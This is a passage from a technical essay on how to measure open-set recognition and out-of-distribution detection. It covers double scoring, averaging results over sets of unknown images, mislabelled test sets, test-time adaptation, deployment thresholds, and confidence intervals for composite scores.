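| ImageNet, far | 79.1% | 79.6% | 0.098 | 0.077 |

The second score helps more with far unknowns than near ones, and the gains in F1 are small even when the best second score is picked from the results. A score can work well as the second score without being a good detector alone. On the far CIFAR-100 test, a score called Gram had the worst F1 and AURC by itself, but the best DS-F1 and DS-AURC when paired with softmax.

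Much of double scoring's consistent advantage, which the researchers present as a validation of the metrics, follows by definition. If one of the two thresholds is set so low that it rejects nothing, the system is the same as one with a single threshold. The best pair of thresholds can therefore never do worse than the best single threshold on the same test, even if the extra score is random noise.

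One set of results in the paper conflicts with this guarantee. DS-F1 on near unknowns was 67.5% when a score called VIM measured novelty and softmax measured the chance of error, but 47.3% when the roles were reversed. The system accepts an input only if both values are high enough, so reversing the roles can't change which inputs it can accept. The lower figure is also far below the 67.4% that softmax achieves alone. Li and colleagues conclude that VIM is unsuitable for predicting errors on known inputs, but a fault in the program's threshold search seems a likelier explanation.

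A better test sets the thresholds on one collection of unknown images and applies them to another. The researchers did this with softmax and the novelty score ReAct, setting the thresholds on CIFAR-10 photographs and testing on handwritten digits.

| Rule | F1 on validation data | F1 on test, validation thresholds | F1 on test, oracle thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax only | 31.5% | 24.4% | 27.2% |
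| ReAct only | 31.7% | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 33.2% | 26.0% | 31.9% |

When the thresholds are chosen on validation data, using both scores still beats ReAct alone by 1.1 points. This is evidence for double scoring, although it covers only one pair of scores and one change of unknown images. The choice of thresholds matters more, since DS-F1 as defined would be 31.9%, while a deployed system with the validation thresholds would get 26.0%. ReAct alone with its best test threshold also beats both scores together with the validation thresholds. For softmax, the threshold chosen on the validation data was 0.927, while the best on the test data was 0.371.

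The paper also introduces a training recipe, SURE+, which combines several existing techniques. With softmax confidence on CIFAR-100, SURE+ raised DS-F1 over ordinary training from 67.4% to 70.7% on near unknowns and from 57.0% to 61.4% on far ones. Its predecessor, SURE, had improved closed-set accuracy from 77.3% to 80.6% but lowered DS-F1 on far unknowns to 53.1%. Nearly all of SURE+'s gain on far unknowns came from the last technique added, which mixes training images with textures and raised DS-F1 from 57.1% to 61.4%.

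### Why far unknowns score lower on CIFAR-100

Far unknowns should be easier to reject than near ones, and the ImageNet scores fit this. On CIFAR-100, however, F1 with softmax is ten points lower for far unknowns than for near ones. Li and colleagues comment that researchers have mostly designed detectors for far unknowns, but that would make the far scores higher.

The sizes of the datasets may explain this instead, because precision falls as the number of unknown inputs rises. The first classifier from the section on measuring accuracy has an F-score of 74% with 1,000 unknown inputs but 40% with 7,000.

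The digit test must have had a high prevalence of unknown inputs. Accepting every input gives an F1 of 2*A*₀/(2 + *r*), where *A*₀ is the closed-set accuracy and *r* is the number of unknown inputs per known one, so the best F1 over all thresholds can't be lower than this. With an accuracy of 77.3%, the reported best of 31.9% is possible only if *r* is at least 2.8. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so the test must have contained at least 28,000 digits. The usual test set of handwritten digits has only 10,000, but the full collection has 70,000, which would make 87.5% of the inputs unknown. By comparison, the usual test set of CIFAR-10, one of the two near collections, has 10,000 images.

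Prevalence probably explains most of the ten-point gap, and two other results from the paper support this. AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, is nearly equal for near and far unknowns, at 80.8% and 79.3%. The area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on it, drops from 84.0% to 66.7%. This explanation is an inference from the sizes and scores, and recomputing DS-F1 with equal numbers of near and far images would test it directly.

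On ImageNet, one of the near collections has 49,000 images, many more than the usual far collections. Difficulty and prevalence probably both lower the near scores there, so the results can't separate their effects.

### Whether a metric should depend on a threshold

*OpenAUC* lists insensitivity to the threshold among the properties a good metric needs. Cruz and colleagues took the opposite view and built Operational Open-Set Accuracy around a threshold an engineer could deploy.

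*OpenAUC* argues that the best threshold depends on the ratio of known to unknown inputs, which developers don't know during training. This is a good reason to use a threshold-free score when comparing methods at an early stage. A method that ranks inputs well but has a badly placed threshold, such as DANCE with its built-in rule, is easy to fix. A threshold-free score also gives developers a training objective before they know the mix of inputs to expect.

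Cruz and colleagues are right about deployment, because a score that depends only on the ranking within a test set can't reveal a failure caused by a uniform shift in confidence. Suppose a new camera lowers every confidence value by 0.2. The inputs stay in the same order, so AUROC, OpenAUC, AURC and AUGRC don't change. But a system with a threshold of 0.6 now refuses every input that used to score below 0.8.

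A score can also be insensitive to the threshold without being neutral. The area under the OSCR curve is the average CCR for an operator who picks the share of unknown inputs to accept at random between 0 and 100%, and so accepts half of them on average.

| System | CCR, up to 5% of unknowns accepted | CCR, more than 5% accepted | Area under the whole curve | Average CCR up to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
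| D | 0.50 | 0.90 | **0.880** | 0.50 |
| E | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.845 | **0.75** |

D scores 3.5 points higher over the whole curve, but an operator who can accept no more than 5% of unknown inputs would lose 25 points of CCR by choosing D. D ranks higher because of the other 95% of the axis, which this operator will never use.

A high area doesn't guarantee much at a strict threshold either. According to a bound in *OpenAUC*, a system with an OpenAUC of *k* that refuses a share *s* of known inputs has a URR of at least 1 − (1 − *k*)/*s*. With an OpenAUC of 0.95, refusing 10% of known inputs guarantees a URR of only 0.5, and refusing 5% guarantees nothing. The actual URR may be much higher, but an operator can't tell from the area alone.

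*OpenAUC* acknowledges the problem for uses such as self-driving cars, which must catch most unknown inputs. It suggests a partial OpenAUC that covers only a chosen range of acceptance rates, but warns that training for it would be harder. The partial area is a good compromise for evaluating finished systems. The evaluator must set a limit on accepted unknowns but not an exact confidence value, so the score averages over the thresholds that matter without depending on a single one. For risk-coverage curves, Jaeger and colleagues likewise allow for examining particular ranges of coverage when the use calls for it.

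Comparing methods over a narrow range of false positive rates requires a large test set. With 1,000 unknown inputs, the part of the OSCR curve below a 1% false positive rate depends on the ten with the highest confidence, and a few mislabelled pictures among them could change the ranking.

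## Combining results over several kinds of unfamiliar input

An animal classifier may receive images of lorries, handwriting or animals outside its known classes, so benchmarks usually test several sets of unfamiliar inputs. Each set gives its own composite score. The method used to combine these scores into one can reverse a ranking, just as the choice of mean or weights within each score can.

### Averages, ranks and the worst set

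The second experiment by Cruz and colleagues, which used easier surrogate unknowns, is a good example. The table compares their method, PostMax, with the softmax baseline on the network Hiera-H. It reports Operational Open-Set Accuracy (OOSA), the researchers' weighted mean of CCR and URR at a threshold chosen in advance.

| Unknown images | Number | OOSA: PostMax | OOSA: softmax | AUROC: PostMax | AUROC: softmax |
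|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 10,000 | **0.863** | 0.808 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| NINCO | 5,900 | **0.733** | 0.730 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| OpenImage-O | 17,600 | **0.885** | 0.810 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Places | 10,000 | **0.801** | 0.748 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| SUN | 10,000 | **0.812** | 0.752 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Textures | 5,100 | **0.813** | 0.746 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 21K-P Hard | 49,000 | 0.634 | **0.673** | 0.77 | 0.73 |

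The next table summarizes the OOSA columns in six ways. The near group contains NINCO and 21K-P Hard, and the far group contains the other five sets.

| Summary | PostMax | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the seven sets | **0.792** | 0.752 |
| Average weighted by number of unknown images | **0.742** | 0.729 |
| Average over the near sets | 0.684 | **0.702** |
| Average over the far sets | **0.835** | 0.773 |
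| Average rank among five methods (lower is better) | **1.14** | 2.21 |
| Worst set | 0.634 | **0.673** |

PostMax scores higher than the baseline on average but lower on its worst set. The same happens with the study's other network, where PostMax averages 0.785 against the baseline's 0.756 but scores 0.647 against the baseline's 0.672 on 21K-P Hard.

Pooling all the unknown images into one test weights each set by its size. The second row of the table approximates this. PostMax's lead shrinks from four points to just over one because 21K-P Hard contains 46% of the unknown images. If the known inputs stay the same, the pooled AUROC is exactly the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of unknown inputs in each set. PostMax's pooled AUROC is 0.86, while its unweighted average is 0.90. Pooling makes sense if the set sizes reflect how often each kind of input appears in real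 use, but here they reflect how many images each set's creators collected.

A plain average over sets removes the effect of set size, but it still depends on which sets the benchmark includes. If there are five far sets and two near ones, the far unknowns, which are easier, get most of the weight. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by reporting separate near and far averages. On their ImageNet benchmark, a detector called KNN, which uses the distance to training images, has an AUROC of 71.1% on near unknowns and 90.2% on far ones. The softmax baseline has 76.0% and 85.2%. KNN leads by one point in an average over all five sets because three of them are far. If near and far count equally, the two methods tie at 80.6%. Neither average shows that each method is about five points better on one group.

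The words "near" and "far" can also mean different things. Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets for small photographs by content, but those for ImageNet by how well detectors did on them. A low average on the near sets for ImageNet is therefore partly a result of the grouping.

Average rank doesn't reflect the size of each lead. PostMax's advantage of 0.003 on NINCO improves its average rank as much as a larger lead on another set would. Average rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose method X beats method Y on two sets and loses on a third, so their average ranks are 1.33 and 1.67. If two more methods finish below both on the first two sets and between them on the third, X's average rank becomes 2.00 while Y's stays at 1.67, so Y now leads even though neither method's results have changed.

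OOSA adds a complication, because its weights normally follow the number of images. URR then has 34% of the weight on Textures and 83% on 21K-P Hard, so an average of the seven scores mixes different valuations of the same mistake. It would be clearer to fix the weight α on CCR first. Since CCR doesn't vary between the sets, the average becomes

α · CCR + (1 − α) · (*v*₁ · URR₁ + *v*₂ · URR₂ + …)

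where *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are the shares of unknown traffic expected from each kind of input, adding up to 1. With a harmonic mean, the order of the two steps would also matter, as it does when averaging over domains.

An operator can check how much the choice of weights affects the ranking of methods. With the published OOSA values and equal weights for the other six sets, the softmax baseline scores higher than PostMax only if 21K-P Hard gets more than 57% of the total weight.

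### What a minimum costs

The score on the worst set suits a cautious buyer, since a high minimum means the system did well on every kind of unknown in the test. But adding a set can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, which penalizes thorough testing. If a system's scores on different sets follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, its expected minimum is 0.758 with three sets, 0.732 with seven and 0.707 with twenty. Minimums from benchmarks with different numbers of sets are therefore not comparable.

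Sampling error also tends to make the minimum too low. If a system's true URR is 0.70 on each of seven sets of 200 images, the lowest measured URR will be about 0.656 on average. The minimum's standard error is about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the average over the seven sets. With 10,000 images per set, the expected minimum rises to 0.694, so the problem mainly affects small sets.

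Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the PostMax reversal, because 21K-P Hard is large and the result recurs with the other network. The threshold is a more plausible cause, because the researchers set it using easier unknown images. PostMax has the higher AUROC even on 21K-P Hard, 0.77 to 0.73, so a stricter threshold might have removed the deficit.

Averaging the worst two sets would make the score depend less on a single set. Here the worst two are the near sets for both methods, so the result is the near average, and the baseline still leads by 1.8 points. Without 21K-P Hard, however, the worst set for both methods is NINCO, and PostMax leads by 0.3 points. Which method leads in the worst case therefore depends on whether 21K-P Hard is a sound test.

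### Known objects in test sets of unknowns

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of twelve test sets that researchers use as unknowns for ImageNet classifiers. They left out the unclear images and counted those that showed an object from any of the 1,000 known classes, even in the background.

| Test set | Images with a known object |
|---|---|
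| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| COOD benchmark | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| Textures, four classes removed | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is in the class lists. For instance, Places includes hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. In other cases the label is new but the picture also shows something familiar. For example, a picture labeled "table knife" may also show a plate.

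These images penalize good systems. Let *p* be the share of supposed unknowns that contain known objects, *b* the share of true unknowns that the system refuses, and *s* the share of images with known objects that it accepts. The measured URR is

(1 − *p*) · *b* + *p* · (1 − *s*)

Systems F and G are hypothetical, and both are tested with *p* = 0.416, the figure for SSB-hard. F refuses 90% of true unknowns and accepts 95% of images with known objects, so its measured URR is 0.546. G refuses 80% of true unknowns and accepts 60% of images with known objects, so its measured URR is 0.634. F is better at both tasks, but its measured URR is nearly nine percentage points lower.

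Bitterwolf and colleagues found this pattern in practice. A strong network recognized oranges behind a flying fox and accepted the picture, which counted as an error. A weaker network classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that it rejected the picture, which counted as correct. On the Species set, more than 85% of one strong detector's "false positives" contained known objects. Removing such images lowered the false positive rate of every detector the researchers plotted, with a larger drop for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance than for the softmax baseline.

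Some of these cases are debatable. A user who photographs a flying fox probably wants to know what the animal is, and "orange" is a poor answer even if the picture contains oranges. The overlaps between class lists are harder to defend, because the classifier's list includes the correct label for an image of hay.

SSB-hard is another name for 21K-P Hard, the set that decided the worst-case comparison. If 41.6% of its images should be accepted, a perfect system would have a measured URR of 0.584. With a CCR of 1 and weights proportional to the number of images, its OOSA would be about 0.65, below the softmax baseline's 0.673. The audit's sample was small, so the perfect system's OOSA could be from about 0.61 to 0.69. Either way, the set can't show which of two good systems is better, and PostMax's lower score may reflect better recognition of known objects. The surrogate unknowns used to set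 the threshold came from SSB-easy, which has an even higher share of known objects.

Cruz and colleagues describe 21K-P Hard as closer to fine-grained categorization than to a typical open-set problem. Rerunning the comparison on a cleaned version would show whether PostMax is really weak on it.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a clean alternative with 64 unknown classes. They checked every image themselves and dropped ambiguous ones. Many detectors didn't consistently beat the softmax baseline on this set, which fits PostMax's tiny lead there. They chose the classes to be varied and difficult, noting that nobody can draw a random sample of all the concepts a system might meet. So even when the sets are clean, an average over them doesn't estimate performance on future unknowns the way a poll estimates public opinion.

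### Whether rankings carry over to new domains

So far the known classes have stayed the same while the unknown ones changed. An operator's known classes usually differ from the benchmark's, so the operator needs to know whether the best detector on the benchmark will also be best on, say, satellite pictures. Results from Zhang and colleagues give reason for doubt. With ImageNet as the known classes, a detector called ASH has an AUROC of 78.2% on near unknowns and 95.7% on far ones, the best of the methods they applied to an ordinary trained classifier. With CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its AUROC is more than 12 points below the softmax baseline's on both near and far unknowns.

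In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors for CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by comparing them with class names. They kept the code and evaluation procedure fixed and varied the known classes across 17 datasets, from birds and food to satellite images and line drawings. They measured the share of unknown images accepted when the system accepts 95% of known ones, so lower is better. The averages cover 16 datasets because the researchers excluded one whose pictures also appeared among its unknowns.

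| Detector | ImageNet | Birds | Satellite | CIFAR-100 | Digits | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68 | 77 | 98 | 87 | 35 | 63.7 | 98 |
| MaxLogit | 75 | **2** | 61 | 65 | 24 | 51.3 | 100 |
| Energy | 97 | 21 | 22 | 78 | 33 | 68.1 | 100 |
| MCM | 61 | 23 | 98 | 83 | 32 | 55.8 | 98 |
| GL-MCM | 51 | 47 | 88 | 68 | 32 | 52.4 | 96 |
| Mahalanobis | 96 | **2** | **0** | **39** | **0** | **34.9** | 96 |
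| NegLabel | **47** | **2** | 38 | 89 | 70 | 36.5 | **89** |

Every detector accepts 89% or more of unknown images on at least one of the 16 datasets. Mahalanobis has the best average, but it accepts more than 80% of unknowns on four datasets, including ImageNet. NegLabel does so on only one. A buyer would choose Mahalanobis by average or NegLabel by worst case, but would still need to check the detector on their own domain.

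The researchers trace the reversals to two properties of CLIP's similarity scores. *Level* is how closely the picture matches its best class name, and *sharpness* is how far that match exceeds the average over all the names. MaxLogit uses the level, but MCM, like any softmax score, does not. With 1,000 ImageNet names, a known picture tends to match one name sharply, which favours MCM. The bird pictures differ from known ones in level, which MCM does not take into account.

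NegLabel relies on a list of extra words from the dictionary database WordNet as examples of what the picture might show instead. It picks nearly the same words for every domain, and about 90% of them are also on the ImageNet list. With these words, NegLabel does 13 points better than MCM on ImageNet but 38 points worse on digits.

Replacing CLIP with two other vision-language models also changed which of the five detectors that need no extra data performed best in seven of 13 domains. Resampling suggests that few of these results were near-ties.

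Even the choice of domain weights affected how the methods ranked. When De la Jara and colleagues gave equal weight to three families of benchmark (ImageNet, CIFAR and digits), GL-MCM scored 38.1 and MaxLogit 40.2, where lower is better. In a broader test with 13 equally weighted domains, MaxLogit scored 41.3 and GL-MCM 44.8.

The proposed remedy is a guard that converts the detector's score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among known images, then uses the lowest of the three. A picture must therefore look normal on all three measures to pass. Over 135 combinations of detector, model and task, the guard lowered the share of unknowns accepted by 5.7 points on average but raised it by 16.0 in the worst case. A milder version lowered the share by only 1.5 points on average but never raised it by more than 1.0. The researchers chose the milder version after seeing where the original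 failed, so it needs testing on new domains.

The study is limited as evidence about unknown classes. Most of the domains share one pool of unknown images, which the researchers didn't filter for overlap with each list of known classes, so some of the counted errors may again not be real errors. The measure also ignores whether known images are labeled correctly. When the known classes are digits, Mahalanobis accepts almost none of the unknown images, but CLIP labels only 38% of digits correctly, so a composite based on CCR couldn't be high.

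Still, the reversals are large enough to cast doubt on choosing a detector by its ImageNet ranking. De la Jara and colleagues recommend reporting the result on the worst domain and retesting whenever the known classes or the model change.

### Known inputs under covariate shift

A tester shouldn't include pictures of known classes among the unknown sets, even if fog or a new artistic style makes them look unfamiliar. Suppose a system refuses 60% of foggy pictures and labels 30% correctly. These pictures give a CCR of 0.30 if the tester counts them as known inputs, but a URR of 0.60 if the tester counts them as unknown. In the second case, the system could raise its score by refusing all of them, including those it now labels correctly.

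In full-spectrum evaluation, Zhang and colleagues put such pictures on the known side and leave the unknown sets unchanged. Their ImageNet version adds three groups to 45,000 ordinary test images:

- ImageNet-C: 10,000 images drawn evenly from 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-R: 30,000 drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of the classes.
- ImageNet-V2: 10,000 newly collected photographs of the same classes.

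The known side is therefore also a pooled test, in which 47% of the images are ordinary and 32% are renditions. With this mix, the fall in closed-set accuracy from 76.2% to 54.4% mentioned in the first section implies an accuracy of about 35% on the shifted images alone.

The same calculation works for AUROC, since pooling known inputs also gives a weighted average. The softmax baseline's fall from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near unknowns implies an AUROC of about 47% for the shifted images alone. A random shifted image of a known class therefore got lower confidence than a random near unknown slightly more than half the time. Any threshold that accepts most of those shifted images also accepts most of the near unknowns.

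The pooled 60.8% hides this failure and depends on the mix of inputs. An operator whose cameras produce noise but never drawings should give ImageNet-R no weight. Reporting CCR separately for ordinary and shifted inputs, at the same threshold, would let readers weight the results by their own mix.

### Systems that adapt while in use

Test-time adaptation updates a model on the unlabelled inputs it receives, to recover accuracy lost under covariate shift. Tent, a simple method, adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. This often helps with corrupted pictures of known classes, but if unknown inputs are mixed in, the network may become more confident about them too.

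Li and Shelhamer (2026) measured both effects in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*. Their stream mixed corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs with an equal number of corrupted house-number images, which the network should reject. The methods SoTTA, SAR and UniEnt are designed to keep unreliable or unknown inputs from distorting the updates. The last three columns use the threshold that gives the highest mixed accuracy, the researchers' term for the plain mean of CCR and URR.

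| Method | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC | CCR | URR | Mixed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 77.9% | – | – | – |
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 59.8% | 65.0% |
| SoTTA | **86.3%** | 68.1% | **73.0%** | 44.0% | 58.5% |
| SAR | 85.5% | 80.9% | 66.1% | 78.5% | 72.3% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | **87.2%** | 65.2% | **89.5%** | **77.4%** |

SoTTA has the highest accuracy on known inputs but is the worst at rejecting unknown ones, with a lower AUROC than the network that didn't adapt at all. UniEnt makes its predictions more confident on inputs it classifies as known and less confident on the others, which probably explains its better rejection. At these thresholds, and if both kinds of mistake count equally, SoTTA handles more inputs correctly only when fewer than about 15% of them are unknown.

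The threshold was the same whether the researchers tuned it on the test corruptions or on four others. This guards against one form of leak from the test data into tuning, but a new kind of corruption is a milder test than a new kind of unknown.

Adaptation can reverse which unknown inputs are harder to reject. The researchers replaced the house numbers with photographs from CIFAR-100, which are much more similar to the known images. UniEnt's AUROC fell from 87.2% to 81.5%, as expected, but SoTTA's rose from 68.1% to 77.7% and Tent's from 70.0% to 77.0%. Li and Shelhamer write that URR was lower for every method with the similar images, but in their results SoTTA's rose from 44.0% to 63.5%. A benchmark's near group may therefore not be harder than its far group for a system that adapts.

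The share of unknown inputs also affects the scores. On corrupted ImageNet images, the researchers raised the share of unknowns in each batch from 25% to 50% and then 75%. The network without adaptation kept the same accuracy and AUROC throughout, because its predictions don't depend on the other inputs. Accuracy on known inputs fell from 36.7% to 32.4% for UniEnt and from 29.6% to 18.4% for SAR. AUROC fell from 45.2% to 39.2% for Tent but rose from 47.2% to 53.6% for UniEnt. That rise contradicts the paper's statement that all the detection measures got worse.

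All these AUROCs are close to chance or below it, and the test set may be part of the reason. The unknown images came from ImageNet-O, a set of pictures selected because a ResNet-50 confidently misclassified them, and most of the methods here adapted a ResNet-50. The audit also found known objects in about a fifth of the set. If a worst-case summary included ImageNet-O, the result for any similar network would probably be its ImageNet-O score.

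Li and Shelhamer also sent the unknown inputs in bursts of one, two or three batches between batches of known images. They conclude that adaptation methods are much less sensitive to bursts than to mixed batches. But when unknowns went from half to three quarters of the stream, UniEnt's accuracy fell by nearly the same amount in both cases, 3.1 points with mixed batches and 3.2 with bursts.

The composite score of a system that adapts during testing depends on the test stream as well as the model. Anyone who reports such a score should state the share of unknown inputs and how they arrived, and ideally repeat the test with several proportions of known and unknown inputs. Averaging over more sets of unknowns can't reveal this dependence if every set makes up half of the stream.

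## Judging from the score whether a system is fit to deploy

If a supplier reports an H-score of 0.69 for its assistant and asks a bank to approve it, the bank can't decide from that number alone. It also needs the in-distribution accuracy, the out-of-distribution rejection rate, a minimum for each, and the size of the test. It should also find out which customers the system refuses most often and who will handle their requests.

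### Recovering the two rates

If the supplier discloses the harmonic mean *H* and one rate *a*, the bank can calculate the other:

*b* = *aH*/(2*a* − *H*)

System B has a CCR of 0.70 and a URR of 0.68, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.69. A system with a CCR of 0.53 and a URR of 0.99 has the same score but fails on 470 of every 1,000 known queries, compared with 300 for B. A system with a CCR of 0.99 and a URR of 0.53 also scores 0.69 but accepts 470 of every 1,000 unknown queries. If the harmonic mean is *H*, neither rate can be lower than *H*/(2 − *H*), so a score of 0.69 guarantees only that both rates are at least about 0.527.

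The calculation assumes that both rates come from the same threshold and that "accuracy" means CCR. The bank would be safer asking for the counts of known inputs answered correctly, answered wrongly and refused, and of unknown inputs refused and accepted. It should also ask how the supplier set the threshold, since tuning it on the test inputs inflates the score.

Looking at the counts behind a combined score can change the judgment of whether a system is fit to deploy. *AI-Driven Workflow for Automated Colorimetric Isothermal Amplification* describes a program that checks photographs of pathogen tests for empty tubes and invalid controls before it reads the results.

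| Data set | Rejection accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 98.3% | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 96.7% | 0 | 11 |

The program has its lowest accuracy on the third data set, but that is the only one where it let no invalid test through.

The same problem arises with an F1 score in a comparison of chatbots. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called UDRIL and compares it with a two-step method from *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024). In UDRIL, a small classifier answers the messages it is confident about, and a large language model either picks an intent for the others or declares them out of scope. One of the tests, Powerplay11, contains real messages to a gaming company's chatbot. In the table, in-scope accuracy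 corresponds to CCR and out-of-scope recall to URR.

| Method | F1 | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Harmonic mean of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | **0.739** | 0.411 | **0.950** | 0.574 |
| UDRIL | 0.710 | **0.557** | 0.748 | **0.639** |

The method with the better F1 correctly handles only 41% of the messages the chatbot is meant to answer. Zaera and colleagues consider that method of limited practical use, and concede that their own in-scope accuracy isn't ideal either. They attribute the F1 result to the share of out-of-scope messages in the test, which they put at about 68%. Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, who collected the messages, report in *HINT3* (2020) that 708 of the 983 are out of scope, or 72%.

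If only 100 of every 1,000 messages were out of scope, the two-step method would correctly handle about 370 of the 900 in-scope messages and refuse 95 of the 100 out-of-scope ones. UDRIL would correctly handle 501 and refuse 75.

### Requirements instead of a mean

A bank that knows what error rates it can tolerate should set a minimum for both CCR and URR. If CCR must be at least 0.85 and URR at least 0.90, systems A, B and C all fail. A accepts too many unknown queries, C fails on too many known ones, and B, which has the highest harmonic mean, misses both minimums.

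The score can still save some work, because the bank can turn down any system that scores below 0.874, the harmonic mean of two rates that exactly meet these minimums. A system that misses one of them can score up to 0.947, the harmonic mean of a perfect CCR and a URR of 0.90. Between 0.874 and 0.947, the bank has to check the separate rates. For example, a CCR of 0.80 and a URR of 0.99 give a score of 0.885, but the CCR is too low.

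A system that fails at one threshold may pass at another, so it's worth asking for the rates at several thresholds and checking any new threshold on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

A minimum for URR must also specify which unknown inputs it covers. Han, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *A Candidate Verification Gate for Reducing False-Positive Staging*, studied an application at a South Korean hospital that assigns pressure ulcers to one of four stages from photographs. Without a way to refuse, it assigned a stage to at least one region in 269 of 1,138 images of normal skin. The researchers then added a gate, a second classifier that must accept each detected region before the application stages it. This reduced the number to 54.

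| Regions that the gate had to judge | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Detected pressure ulcers, to accept | 106 of 107 |
| False detections on normal skin, to refuse | 284 of 345 |
| Other wounds, to refuse | 25 of 147 |

When the gate has to distinguish pressure ulcers from normal skin, its AUROC is 0.979, and the harmonic mean of its acceptance and refusal rates is 0.90. When it has to distinguish them from diabetic foot ulcers, the AUROC is 0.814 and the harmonic mean is 0.29. The application assigned stages to the foot ulcers that the gate accepted, with an average confidence of 0.905.

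The gate probably accepts other kinds of wounds because its developers trained it to separate lesions from background, such as bare skin and red or round objects. Han and colleagues say that clinicians would need to confirm that pressure caused the wound before interpreting a stage, but they haven't tested this check as a safeguard. The result for pressure ulcers may also be optimistic, because the images came from the data used to develop the detector.

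A hospital would need a separate minimum for each kind of unknown input it expects. Rankings can also reverse between test sets, so a supplier's choice of unknown inputs matters as much as its choice of formula.

### Sampling error

A rate *p* measured on *N* independent inputs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). To find the standard error of the harmonic mean, the delta method treats the score as a straight line near the measured rates. An error in each rate then carries over to the score in proportion to the slope for that rate. The slopes are 2*b*²/(*a* + *b*)² for CCR and 2*a*²/(*a* + *b*)² for URR. Known and unknown inputs are separate samples, so the variances add:

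SE(*H*)² ≈ [2*b*²/(*a* + *b*)²]² · *a*(1 − *a*)/*N*_k + [2*a*²/(*a* + *b*)²]² · *b*(1 − *b*)/*N*_u

Suppose system A is tested on 1,000 known and 100 unknown inputs. Its CCR is 0.90, with a standard error of 0.0095, and its URR is 0.50, with a standard error of 0.05. The score's slope is 0.255 with respect to CCR and 0.827 with respect to URR. Multiplying each standard error by its slope gives contributions of 0.0024 and 0.0413, which combine in quadrature to a standard error of 0.041 for the score.

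The arithmetic mean has a slope of 0.5 with respect to each rate, so its standard error is 0.025. The next table gives the results for all three systems on a test of the same size.

| System | Harmonic mean | Standard error | Arithmetic mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.643 | 0.041 | 0.700 | 0.025 |
| B | 0.690 | 0.025 | 0.690 | 0.024 |
| C | 0.655 | 0.015 | 0.725 | 0.013 |

A's harmonic mean is the least certain because it depends mainly on URR, which was measured on only 100 inputs. An approximate 95% interval for A, two standard errors either side, runs from 0.56 to 0.72 and includes the scores of both B and C. Adding known inputs would hardly reduce the standard error. To reduce it to 0.01, the tester would need about 1,800 unknown inputs.

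The same method works for other composite scores. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023) uses it for F1. If a classifier refuses 70 of 100 unknown inputs and 140 of 1,000 known ones, its F1 for refusals is 0.45, with a standard error of about 0.035.

These formulas become unreliable in small tests. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the usual 95% interval for a proportion contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If a system gets every question right, the estimated standard error is zero, even though its true accuracy is still uncertain. The researchers recommend the Wilson interval, which still has a margin of error in that case. If an assistant refuses all 20 unknown queries in a test, the Wilson interval for its URR runs from 0.84 to 1.

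An approver can require the entire Wilson interval to be at or above the minimum URR. If the minimum is 0.90, a system must refuse at least 96 of 100 unknown inputs, or 919 of 1,000. A supplier who reports 92% on 100 inputs has a measured rate above the minimum but hasn't shown that the true rate is at least 0.90.

Some scores require much larger test sets than others. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) examined confidence intervals across 24 imaging tasks and found that reliable intervals required anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand cases. Scores averaged by class required more cases than scores averaged by input. They also note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals when they seek approval for AI-enabled medical devices.

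### Comparing two systems on the same inputs

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) analysed 347 publications and found many unsubstantiated claims that one system outperforms another.

When two systems take the same test, separate confidence intervals can overstate the uncertainty of the difference between them, because both systems tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose an old version of an assistant refuses 50 of 100 unknown queries, and a new version refuses those 50 and eight more, so the refusal rate rises by 0.08. Treating the two results as independent gives this difference a standard error of 0.070, while comparing the versions query by query gives 0.027.

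A paired bootstrap applies this idea to any composite:

1. Fix both systems and their thresholds.
2. Draw a new set of known inputs at random from the test, with replacement and of the same size as the original, and do the same for the unknown inputs.
3. Compute both systems' scores on this one draw and record the difference.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as a 95% interval.

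If the interval excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to which inputs the test happened to contain. Drawing known and unknown inputs separately keeps the number of each constant. Bowyer and colleagues found that in very small tests, bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely, as the usual interval for a proportion does.

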